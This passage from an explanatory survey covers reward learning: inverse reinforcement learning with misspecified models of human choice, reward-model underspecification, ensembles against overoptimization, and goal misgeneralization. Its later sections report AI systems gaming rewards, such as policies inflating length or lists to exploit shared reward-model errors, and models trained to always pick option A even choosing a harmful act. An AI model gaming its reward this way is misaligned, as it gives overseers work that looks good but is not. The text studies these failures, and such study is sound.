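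Their demonstrators were twelve simulated agents moving around small grids. Some were short-sighted, some misjudged probabilities, and half chose their actions with some randomness. The researchers trained a neural network to model the agents' planning, then inferred the rewards by searching for those that made the network reproduce the demonstrated behaviour. To score each method, they planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the available true reward that plan earned.

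| Method | Share of the maximum reward, averaged over demonstrators |
|---|---|
| Assume a perfect planner | 67.0% |
| Assume a noisy planner | 79.7% |
| Learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| Learn planner and reward together, starting from a near-perfect planner | 86.4% |
| Learn planner and reward together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The method in the last row best predicted what demonstrators would do in new grids. For the perfect demonstrator, it predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 62.0% for the method that used known rewards. As the theorem implies, a learner can predict people well and still be wrong about what they want.

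Learning the planner also lost some reward, because the network planned only approximately. When the demonstrator was perfect, an exact planning algorithm recovered 98.1% of the reward, while the network trained on known rewards recovered 86.9%. But the exact algorithm recovered only 8.7% when the demonstrator was noisy.

These results show that modest assumptions can be enough when they are true. Shah and colleagues made them true by writing the demonstrators' rewards and giving each demonstrator the same planner in every task. Real people may use different mental shortcuts in different tasks, and someone has to decide in which tasks their reward is known.

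A person's bias can help a learner infer their reward if the learner has the right model of the bias. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) describe a driver behind a slower car. A far-sighted driver merges in the same way whatever speed they prefer, so their behaviour reveals nothing about that preference. A short-sighted driver starts to overtake only if they like speed, so their behaviour does reveal it. In simulations, most of the biases they tested could make the reward easier to infer than perfect rationality did. However, a learner that treated a biased person as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Modelling the right type of bias helped even when the learner had its strength wrong.

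### Evidence other than choices

The theorem also assumes that behaviour is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate how other evidence could help with a poker player, Alice, whose hand beats any that her opponent Bob could hold except four tens. Bob is playing very confidently, and Alice calls, which ends the hand. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he holds the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but the calculation behind it would show which is right. To read that calculation, an observer must already know which parts of it represent the cards and which represent Bob, and working that out for a human brain is itself a hard problem.

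Asking Alice is easier, but her answer is another piece of behaviour. A planner that lies about its reward could give the same answer as an honest one. Her answer is useful because we assume that people usually mean what they say.

Language models have learned much of what people say about themselves and each other. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024) recalled worrying in the 2010s that a robot told to clean a room would demolish a carefully built house of cards. By 2024, Google's Gemini model could tell that the owner probably wanted to keep it. But such models' answers were not yet stable enough to use as a training target. Dragan described asking a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when asked to explain itself and yes when asked only for a yes or no.

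### How much a wrong model of the chooser matters

Since no model of human choice is exactly right, we need to know how far a small error in the model can distort the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, study a learner that assumes people choose according to a model f when they really follow a model g. Each model turns a reward into a policy. If the true reward is R*, the learner sees g(R*) and returns a reward that would produce the same policy under f. They call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

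- Whenever f(R1) = g(R2), the rewards R1 and R2 are at most ε apart. The learned reward is then close to the true one.
- Whenever f(R1) = f(R2), the rewards are also at most ε apart, so f would work on data that it describes correctly.
- f can produce every policy that g produces, so the learner always finds a reward that fits.
- f and g are not the same model.

The distance between two rewards runs from 0 to 1 and depends on how they rank policies. It is 0 if the rankings are identical, 1 if they are opposite, and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs of rewards. Potential shaping and rescaling don't change it.

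If the learner is wrong about how noisy a person's choices are, it gets the scale of the reward wrong but still ranks policies correctly. But Skalse and Abate proved that if the assumed discount differs at all from the person's real one, the standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same is true of any error in the assumed transition probabilities.

This can happen in the fork, where the returns are 9 and 4 at a discount of 0.9, if the learner assumes a discount of 0.89. A reward of 899 for the first step to the left and −1,000 for the second then fits the behaviour perfectly, since 899 − 0.89 × 1,000 = 9. But at the correct discount of 0.9, the same reward gives 899 − 900 = −1, so an agent trained on it would go right.

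An arbitrarily small error in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking of two options. If tea is worth 0.001 more than coffee to a noisy chooser, they pick tea 50.025% of the time. If coffee is worth 0.001 more, they pick tea 49.975% of the time. The rankings are opposite, but the policies differ by only 0.05 percentage points. Skalse and Abate proved that every model in which behaviour changes continuously with the reward has this weakness.

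These are worst cases. A person whose choices are so evenly split usually cares little about the outcome, but the distance ignores scale, so it gives their preference the same weight as any other. The discount example again requires enormous rewards that nearly cancel, and Skalse and Abate note that restricting the learner to plausible rewards can help only if the true reward is among them. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, the damage depended heavily on the type of error. A learner that assumed a perfect planner still recovered 87.5% of the reward when the demonstrator was overconfident, but only 7.0% when the demonstrator also chose noisily.

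Small errors in the model are therefore not always serious, but a nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. Skalse and Abate observe elsewhere that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science.

### Separating beliefs from preferences

People act on what they believe, so a learner can mistake a false belief for a preference. Suppose someone carries an umbrella, and the effort counts as a loss of 0.8 to them. They may think that rain has a 20% chance and getting wet would be a loss of 10, or that rain has a 40% chance and getting wet would be a loss of 5. The expected loss from leaving the umbrella at home is 2 in both cases. Now suppose an assistant has the correct figure for the chance of rain, which is 10%. It should pack the umbrella if getting wet is a loss of 10, because the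 expected loss is then 1, but not if getting wet is a loss of 5, because the expected loss is then 0.5. An evaluator who approves of a dirty room because the camera is covered poses the same problem, since the approval reflects a false belief about the room.

Choices alone supply too few numbers to separate people's rewards from their beliefs. In an environment with ten states and two actions, a policy consists of ten independent probabilities. By Rawat and Rust's count, the person's rewards, beliefs and discount together involve more than 200 unknowns. Economists often assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which researchers can estimate from data. Researchers can instead assume the reward and infer the beliefs. For professional tennis players, they assumed that a server wants only to win the game and estimated what the players believed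 about where to serve. Either approach works only if its assumption is right. Under rational expectations, researchers would attribute the student's missed deadline to her preferences.

Travel data pose the same difficulty. A driver who avoids the fastest road may dislike it, not know about it, or have no access to it. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of route-choice research, warns that if a model omits beliefs and constraints, their effects can be included in the learned reward. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) explains how this happens when an agent can't see the full state of its environment. An error in the assumed dynamics changes the estimate of which states the agent was probably in. This changes the features the learner attributes to each trajectory, which in turn changes the reward it infers from people's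 comparisons. The analysis assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features with weights of limited size, which excludes the worst cases, where enormous rewards nearly cancel.

### People who are still learning

Beliefs also change with experience. Someone may watch films of many genres before discovering that they like thrillers best, and a recommender that treats every early choice as a considered preference will predict their tastes poorly. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) study a predictor that is given such a person's choices but not how much the person enjoyed each one.

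They first assume only that the person is a no-regret learner, meaning that the average gap between the person's choices and the best fixed choice shrinks to zero over time. The predictor can then do almost as well as the person by guessing that the latest choice is the best one. But no method can reliably recover the full reward. For example, a person who ends up watching only thrillers may never reveal whether comedies are a close second or a distant one.

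The predictor can learn more from a person whose choices stay noisy as their estimates improve. If they keep watching some comedies, the proportion of comedies among their choices eventually shows how much less they enjoy them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that a predictor can recover the reward from these proportions if it knows how noisy the choices are and the sum of the rewards. Both results depend on the person getting better at pursuing their own reward. This assumption is also normative and excludes the minimizer, but it is weaker than assuming that people choose well from the start.

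### When people have no complete ranking

Every result so far assumes that the person has a reward function for the learner to find. Such a function ranks any two outcomes or makes them exactly equal, but people may be unable to compare some outcomes. Suppose someone can't rank a well-paid job abroad against a job near their family. A small raise makes the job abroad better than before, but they still can't rank the two. If the jobs had been exactly equal, the person would prefer the job abroad after the raise.

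Most preference data hide such gaps because people have to pick one of two options. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that this practice can make a fully rational person look irrational. Suppose a person forced to choose between the job near home and the job abroad picks each half the time, whether or not the job abroad comes with the raise, but picks the job abroad with the raise over the same job without it 73% of the time. No set of scores fits all three results. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about −0.32 for the job abroad, 0 for the job near home and 0.32 for the job abroad with the raise. These scores impose a ranking that the person doesn't have, and the learner will treat the person's departures from it as noise.

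Letting people answer "incomparable" avoids this, but that answer is ambiguous. Drago and colleagues note that it can result from missing information, an unclear question or some irrationality, as well as from conflicting objectives. More information might help with the first. If the objectives do conflict, finding the smallest number of them that explains a set of answers is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Even with a perfect list of objectives, an assistant could not tell which job to accept on the person's behalf, because the person has no settled way to weigh salary against family for the data to reveal.

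## Reward models that agree in training and disagree afterwards

Without a complete theory of human choice, developers fit a reward model to the comparisons they have and test it on comparisons they held back. Many different reward models could pass this test equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call this underspecification and apply the term to a pipeline, which is the whole procedure that turns training data into a predictor, including the type of network and the final test.

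### Underspecification and structural failure

A model can also fail after training because its training data favour the wrong behaviour, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They give the example of a network that diagnosed skin cancer from photographs and relied heavily on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The doctors may have known things that the photographs don't show, so the most accurate predictor for those photographs has to use the ink. That predictor becomes unreliable on lesions that no doctor has marked.

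In an underspecified pipeline, some predictor that ignores the misleading feature is just as accurate on the training distribution, so designers can require better behaviour without losing accuracy there. A network that ignored the ink, however, would be less accurate on its training distribution.

D'Amour and colleagues tell the two cases apart by training the same model several times, changing only something arbitrary, such as the random seed. They then run stress tests, with inputs designed to probe behaviour that the held-out data don't cover. Underspecification makes the retrained models vary on these tests, whereas a structural failure makes them all worse in the same way. The models varied in every application the researchers tried, including medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

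Variation of this kind is strong evidence of underspecification, but uniform failure is weaker evidence of a structural problem. Models that differ only in their seed share an architecture and often a starting network, so they may all generalize in the same way even when the training data also fits other reward functions.

### Twenty-five reward models per task

*Helping or Herding?* reports a test of this kind on reward models. In 2023, researchers at Google pretrained T5, a type of language model, from scratch at three sizes, with five different seeds for each size. The seed fixed the network's initial weights and the sample of general text it learned from. For each of three tasks, the researchers then turned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, which gave them 25 reward models per task at each size. The tasks were summarizing Reddit posts,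 replying as a helpful assistant, and writing news summaries that agree with the article.

The 25 models in each group were almost equally accurate on held-out data. The researchers then compared them through best-of-n selection, in which a policy generates n responses to a prompt and the system returns the one that the reward model scores highest. The table shows how often two reward models picked the same response out of 16.

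| Task and model size | Held-out accuracy (standard deviation) | Same choice, shared pretraining | Same choice, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million parameters | 65.8% (0.3) | 69.5% | 44.7% |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million | 69.3% (0.7) | 65.1% | 39.4% |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion | 71.4% (0.8) | 56.7% | 40.0% |
| Assistant replies, 220 million | 66.7% (0.7) | 62.0% | 40.6% |
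| Assistant replies, 770 million | 68.5% (0.4) | 57.9% | 41.3% |
| Assistant replies, 3 billion | 69.2% (0.6) | 54.7% | 43.6% |

Models with different pretraining chose different responses in 55% to 61% of cases. Some of this disagreement is unavoidable, since several of the 16 candidates may be almost equally good. With only two candidates, the same models agreed about 80% of the time. The difference between the last two columns is more informative, because it shows that sharing a pretraining run raised agreement by 11 to 26 percentage points even though every model had learned from the same human preferences. The preference data alone therefore did not determine which responses the models chose.

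### How selection finds a model's errors

Best-of-n selection makes a reward model's errors matter more than they do on held-out data. Each score is the response's true quality plus an error. Even if the errors average zero over all responses, they average above zero over the selected ones, because overrating a response makes it more likely to be selected.

Suppose a reward model's score is the sum of a response's quality and an independent error, each following a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The higher-scoring of two responses has an average score of 0.80, and the highest-scoring of 16 has an average score of 2.50. In both cases, half of the average comes from quality and half from error. A second reward model with independent errors would give the top response among the 16 an average score of only 1.25. A second model that shared some of the first one's errors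 would give it an average score between 1.25 and 2.50.

The T5 reward models followed this pattern. When a 3-billion-parameter model chose the best of 64 Reddit summaries, it gave its choices an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. The gap between the model's own score and the score from models with different pretraining grew from 0.15 with two candidates to 0.53 with 64. In *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, a workshop version of the study, Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues describe the relation between policy and reward model as semi-adversarial, because selection favors outputs on which reward models are more likely to disagree.

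In the bell-curve example, quality still rises as the number of candidates grows, but it can fall if a rare kind of bad response gets very high scores. Suppose 1% of responses contain a flaw that makes them score higher than all others. The highest-scoring of 16 candidates then has the flaw 15% of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 has it 47% of the time. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same calculation for scores in general and finds that, with 64 candidates, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of the score distribution. A defect confined to that 1% would barely change an average over a held-out test set.

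Reinforcement learning has a similar effect through repeated small changes to the policy. With the usual penalty for departing from the starting model, weighted by λ, the ideal result multiplies each response's starting probability by e^(score/λ) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two responses are equally good but the reward model overrates one by 1, training multiplies the odds in favour of the overrated response by e^2, or about 7, when λ is 0.5, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) shows that the true reward lost by training on an imperfect score grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

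Overoptimization occurs when developers optimize a learned reward so far that the quality it stands for stops improving or falls. The reward itself is wrong in this case, unlike when a policy learns another goal from a correct reward. *Helping or Herding?* trained summarization policies on single reward models, progressively lowering the penalty weight λ, and scored the results with a larger reward model. With the smallest training reward models, the average score rose from −0.97 to −0.40 as λ fell from 0.5 to 0.1, then dropped to −1.78 at 0.01. With the largest training reward models, it rose throughout, from −0.74 to 1.73.

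### What later work adds about pretraining

The 2023 reward models were small by current standards, but later studies found the same kind of disagreement in other models. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that shared one frozen copy of Google's Gemma-2B-IT. Only their final scoring layers were trained, separately but on the same data. Their scores still differed by more than a harmless constant offset.

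*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama, including a pair that one developer had trained on the same preference data. When that pair scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own pairs with identical data and settings. The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement higher, while the Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships higher. The original language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

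The difference between the reward models depends on the model family rather than chance, so retraining Llama-based reward models with new seeds would probably not reveal it. All the retrained models might favour "Freedom", and the test that D'Amour and colleagues propose would then wrongly suggest a structural problem in the preference data.

The second change was to the amount of data. More comparisons narrowed the gap between Llama and Gemma, whereas more rooms with a working camera never helped the cleaning robot. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap shrank early in training and then stopped shrinking. With roughly 100,000 or more from a different dataset, it mostly disappeared. Part of the disagreement therefore came from having too few comparisons, rather than from something comparisons can never reveal. Reward models built on Qwen, a Chinese model family, still differed from both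 the Llama and Gemma models after 100,000 comparisons.

### Combining several reward models

If reward models make different errors, developers can reduce the damage by using several at once. *RewardUQ* (2026) calls such ensembles the predominant way to estimate how uncertain a learned reward is. Each member scores the response, and a rule combines the scores. A pessimistic rule gives a lower combined score when the members disagree. Inverse reward design applies the same caution to hand-written rewards.

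The following table shows four rules applied to invented scores from five reward models. The good response has a true quality of 1, and both poor responses have a true quality of 0.

| Response | Five scores | Mean | Median | Minimum | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, scored correctly | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor, overrated by one model | 6, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | −1.2 |
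| Poor, overrated by all | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The first reward model alone would rank the second response highest by a wide margin. The mean reduces its lead over the good response to 0.2, and the other three rules remove that lead, but none of the four rules helps with the third response.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derived a formula that connects several of these rules:

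pessimistic reward = −β × log(average of e^(−r/β)).

Here r runs over the members' scores, and β controls how pessimistic the formula is. A very large β gives the mean, and a β close to 0 gives the minimum. For the second response in the table, the formula gives 0.22 at β = 1. If the scores are normally distributed, the formula reduces to the mean minus σ²/(2β), where σ² is the variance of the scores.

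That shortcut can be badly wrong for other distributions. For the second response it gives 1.2 − 5.76/2 = −1.68, lower than any of the five scores. The variance is also hard to estimate from a few models. Hahami and colleagues put the typical error at about 71% for an ensemble of five. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it explains what each rule assumes but not which works best in practice.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2024) reported encouraging results from the first large experiments with such rules on language models. It used a set-up from Gao and colleagues in which a much larger "gold" reward model stands in for people, supplying the preferences used to train smaller reward models and measuring the true quality of the results. The paper tested both the minimum of the ensemble's rewards and their mean minus a multiple of their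 variance. Both rules practically eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n selection and improved performance by up to 70%, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. In reinforcement learning, ensembles always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model prevented it.

*Helping or Herding?* reports more modest gains with preferences from real people. The researchers built ensembles of five and measured how often a larger reward model scored the selected response above one from the starting policy. For the best of 64 Reddit summaries with the largest ensemble members, the win rates were:

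- 85.3% for a single reward model.
- 87.3% for the mean of five models that shared their pretraining.
- 90.0% for the mean of five models with different pretraining. For the same five models, the mean minus the standard deviation reached 89.5%, the median 88.9% and the minimum 88.3%.

The choice of ensemble members thus mattered more than the choice of rule for combining their scores. Comparisons leave a separate additive constant undetermined for each prompt, so the researchers had to deal with these constants before they could compute medians and minimums. They did this by pulling the two scores in each training pair towards a sum of zero.

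Under reinforcement learning, ensembles of differently pretrained models again did best, but they did not always prevent a decline. When the ensemble averaged the smallest models' rewards, the average score the larger model gave Reddit summaries fell from −0.34 to −0.82 as the penalty weight dropped from 0.03 to 0.01. Single models did much worse, at −1.78.

The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences as the ensemble members, so it may have shared some of their errors. The researchers therefore also used PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those preferences, to compare responses. Ensembles still beat single models in these comparisons, but there was more overoptimization than the larger reward model had detected. This suggests that an evaluator trained on the same data can miss some of the overoptimization.

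### Errors that every member shares

Policies trained on the ensembles in the 2023 study still learned several tricks that raised every member's score. In the preference data for the assistant task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so the data gave no apparent reason to favour them. After reinforcement learning, the share of lists rose to about 50% for the ensemble and for three of its five members. Different reward models seem to have filled a gap in the data in the same way. If so, retraining would not expose the gap.

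The Reddit summaries grew longer for a different reason. People slightly preferred longer summaries, and the policy trained with the ensemble doubled the length of its summaries, far beyond anything in the preference data. In the news task, all members of the ensemble favoured short summaries with few numbers, presumably because fewer specific claims make a contradiction with the article less likely. The researchers suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well when the choice between two responses is close, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

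Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, proved that the scores from an ensemble of reward models aren't enough to detect an error that all the models share. If five models each give a response a score of 3, its quality could be 3 with no error, or 0 with an error of 3 in every model. We can add any amount to a response's quality and subtract it from every model's error without changing any score. The amount can differ between responses to the same prompt, so it can change which one is best. Ruling out a shared error requires evidence from outside the ensemble, such as a program that checks the answer.

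Additional models are less useful when their errors are correlated. If n models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) models with independent errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models acting as judges. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they were worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent.

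*SynthAVE* (2026) gives similar figures for 21 judge configurations in online retail. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.36, so together they were worth about 2.6 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth less than 2.8. The correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. Using judges from several families should therefore help, and it is much cheaper than pretraining a model five times, but a large shared error remains. Both studies concern language-model judges rather than reward models, but the same formula applies to both.

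Theory and recent experiments both indicate that averaging reward models helps only with errors that differ between models. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that training on the mean of many reward models approaches the result of training on the true reward if the models' errors average out to zero, and that overoptimization persists if the models share errors. Afrin and Shihab measured the practical benefit on 120 grade-school math problems. They used an ensemble of five reward models to choose one of 32 answers that a small language model wrote for each problem.

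Selecting answers by the mean of the five scores gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the best single reward model. The minimum and an uncertainty penalty each reached 10.8%, too close to the mean's result to tell them apart. About 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32 answers, so every method missed most of the problems it could have gotten right. The language model solved only 3% of the problems on a typical attempt, so this is a narrow test, but the result agrees with the 2023 finding that the choice of rule matters little.

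### Pessimism with one reward model

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) proposes a method intended to avoid relying on disagreement between reward models. A second, smaller network learns to predict the internal features that the reward model computes for typical responses. Its predictions are accurate for familiar responses and worse for unusual ones. The method subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward, so an unusual response needs a higher score to be selected. Because the penalty measures unfamiliarity, it could in principle catch an error that every member of an ensemble shares.

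The researchers used Llama 3.2 3B to write up to 512 candidate answers per problem. They trained the second network only on answers to GSM8K, which contains grade-school mathematics problems, and also tested it on harder mathematics and a broad set of reasoning tasks. Each cell in the table gives the highest accuracy at any number of candidates, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
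|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K and reduced it on the other two tests. But choosing the most typical answer, without using any reward, beat the reward model on all three tests and beat the combined method on the two harder ones. Much of the improvement may come from relying less on a poor reward model. In one of the researchers' examples, the penalty rejected a long, wrong answer that also lacked the required format for the final number, so it partly favors answers that follow the format.

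This approach also has a drawback when the best response is unusual. It might not have stopped the assistants from writing lists, since lists made up 8% of the preference data and would not have looked especially unfamiliar.

### When more candidates make the result worse

Gui and colleagues asked how common such declines are. They first worked out the effects of different kinds of error, assuming that true quality has an upper limit and that errors are independent of it. With bell-curve errors, the selected response keeps improving as the number of candidates grows. If extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve, the selected response's average quality eventually falls back to that of a random response, because huge scores then come mostly from huge errors. Average quality can fall even lower if errors vary most for bad responses, since bad responses then produce most of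 the extreme scores.

They then tested 13 learned reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using existing sets of 32 responses per prompt. In 59 of the 65 combinations of model and task, the top-scoring eighth of responses was at least as good as the average response. The six exceptions all involved writing code. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two candidate responses, and its accuracy was 5.9 percentage points lower with 32. Using any of three others at all was worse than picking a response at random, by 7.6 to 17.1 points with 32 candidates.

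Gui and colleagues also found no clear decline on GSM8K with up to 256 candidates when four reward models saw both the question and the answer, but Yu and colleagues found a large decline with 512. The teams used different reward models and generated the answers with different language models, and Yu and colleagues' reward models were comparatively small. A decline in best-of-n selection therefore seems to depend on the combination of task, policy and reward model. A test with 32 candidates also can't rule out a decline at 512.

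Their remedy is to limit the number of candidates where a test shows that the highest-scoring responses are bad. They chose the limit using half of the prompts and checked it on the other half. In the six bad combinations, the limit raised accuracy by 9.2 percentage points over always using 32 candidates. Across all 65 combinations, the average gain was 0.85 points. Ordinary ranking accuracy was almost as good as their own measure at predicting where a limit would help. Both measures require responses whose true quality is known, and a program can check quality for code or mathematics but not for a reply that needs tact.

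## Systems that learn another goal from a correct reward

Overoptimization begins with an error in the reward model, so a perfect reward model would prevent it. But even a perfect reward can fail to determine which goal the policy learns, as it did for the cleaning robot with dirt sensors in the floor. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system trained on a correct reward keeps its skills in new situations but pursues an unintended goal.

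The idea took its present form in two papers from 2022. Langosco and colleagues first demonstrated it experimentally, using agents that play video games. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues named the idea and extended it to systems trained without reinforcement learning.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past obstacles and enemies, and receives a reward of 10 for touching a coin and no reward for anything else. In the version that Langosco and colleagues used for training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, next to a wall. Their agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

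The researchers then placed the coin at random in new levels. The agent still avoided the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had fitted its training equally well. This is experimental unidentifiability, because moving the coin is enough to tell the two goals apart.

Training on 100,000 different levels had not helped, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the agent went for the coin far more often in the test, and more randomization helped further. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network and training algorithm, and found that varying the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

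The remedy worked less well in a maze. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to reach a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still went to that corner. They then trained it with the cheese placed anywhere within a region around the corner, and the mouse kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

"Reach the end of the level" is only one description of what the CoinRun agent learned. The agent might have been heading for the end wall or just moving right. To distinguish between these goals, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, which supports "move right".

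The agent has a second component, called a critic, which predicts future reward and helps train the part that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and its predictions were about the same whether or not a coin was visible. The two components had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Even if the critic had learned to value the coin correctly, the agent might not have pursued it.

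### Lost skill, wrong reward or wrong goal

An agent can also fail in a new situation because it loses its skill. Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in CoinRun by changing the contrast of the agent's input images. A misspecified reward is a third possibility. If the designers had rewarded the agent for reaching the end of the level, it would have run past the coin in the same way but received full reward.

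| Situation in CoinRun | Skill | Score on the training reward | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image contrast changes and the agent gets stuck | Lost | Low | Loss of capability |
| The coin moves and the agent runs past it | Kept | Low | Goal misgeneralization |
| The reward is for reaching the end, and the agent runs past the coin | Kept | High | Misspecified reward |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction between a wrong reward and a wrong goal, and uses the coin as its example of a wrong goal. Its example of a wrong reward is an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly.

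In a real product, it can be hard to tell whether the system learned another goal from a correct reward or the reward itself was wrong. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but it gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training may have included few harmful questions, so that "give an informative answer" fitted the data as well as the intended goal did. But OpenAI had told its labellers to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have preferred the harmful answer, in which case the reward was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave the question open because it depends on what the labellers rewarded.

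Both papers also give a more precise definition. Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of an observed path τ. A "device" follows fixed reactions to what is in front of it, while an "agent" chooses actions that tend to earn some reward R. Each explanation gives the path a probability, averaged over the possible rewards or the possible devices d:

p_agent(τ) = sum over R of p(τ | R) × prior(R)

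p_device(τ) = sum over d of p(τ | d) × prior(d)

A policy has misgeneralized its goal if it earns little of the intended reward in the new environment and its paths are, on average, more likely under the agent explanation.

The researchers tested this definition on a 20-by-20 grid. Direct paths to where the goal used to be were roughly 8 million times as probable under the agent explanation as under the device explanation. The definition gave only a 7% probability that an agent had produced the paths that mostly wandered at random. However, the researchers constructed these paths by rule rather than recording them from trained policies. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, so calling the CoinRun agent goal-directed still relies on judgement.

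Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without assuming that the system represents a goal internally. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal if the system performs the corresponding task well in the setting in question. A system is capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief further training, is enough to make it perform the task well, though Shah and colleagues call this account of capability provisional. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the system is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

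The definition of goal misgeneralization in Shah et al. (2022) also covers a case with no reward. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, a prompt with ten example dialogues. In each one, a user asked for the value of an expression such as x + y − 3, and the computer asked for the two unknown values before answering. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt told it to answer once it knew all the values. The ten examples were correct, but they were also consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

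### When the correct answer is always A

Experiments have produced similar failures in language models trained with reinforcement learning. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) turned 1,266 grade-school mathematics problems into four-option multiple-choice questions. They always made option A the correct answer and rewarded models for choosing it. The reward was right for every question, but a model could earn it either by solving the problem or by always choosing A.

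The researchers trained ten models from three families and tested them on 135 new problems with the options shuffled. Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and it chose A 94% of the time, up from 26%. Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. When the options were also shuffled during its training, it got 67% right. The larger Qwen models kept most of their accuracy. Size alone doesn't explain this, since Llama 3.1-8B was larger than one of them.

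Some of the models that chose A could still solve the problems. In up to 29% of the test problems, depending on the model, the written reasoning reached the correct number but the model then chose a wrong option, usually A. A program measured this by comparing the last number in the reasoning with the correct answer. When a language model judged the reasoning instead, the figure was as high as 66%, but it also flagged many such cases in models trained on shuffled options, where the program found almost none. The program's figure is therefore the safer estimate.

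After 200 more training steps with shuffled options, several models returned almost to normal, another indication that the skill had survived. This fits Shah and colleagues' criterion that a little tuning should restore the intended behaviour. Other models kept part of the habit.

The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions in areas such as biology and management, Qwen2.5-1.5B chose A 77% of the time, compared with 27% after training on shuffled options. In two of its three training runs, it still chose A about 84% of the time after the extra training. Given a choice between a harmful act and honest work, the model chose the harmful act in 84% of samples when that was option A and never when it was option B. This test used a single question, but swapping the options shows that the model was responding to their position rather than their content.

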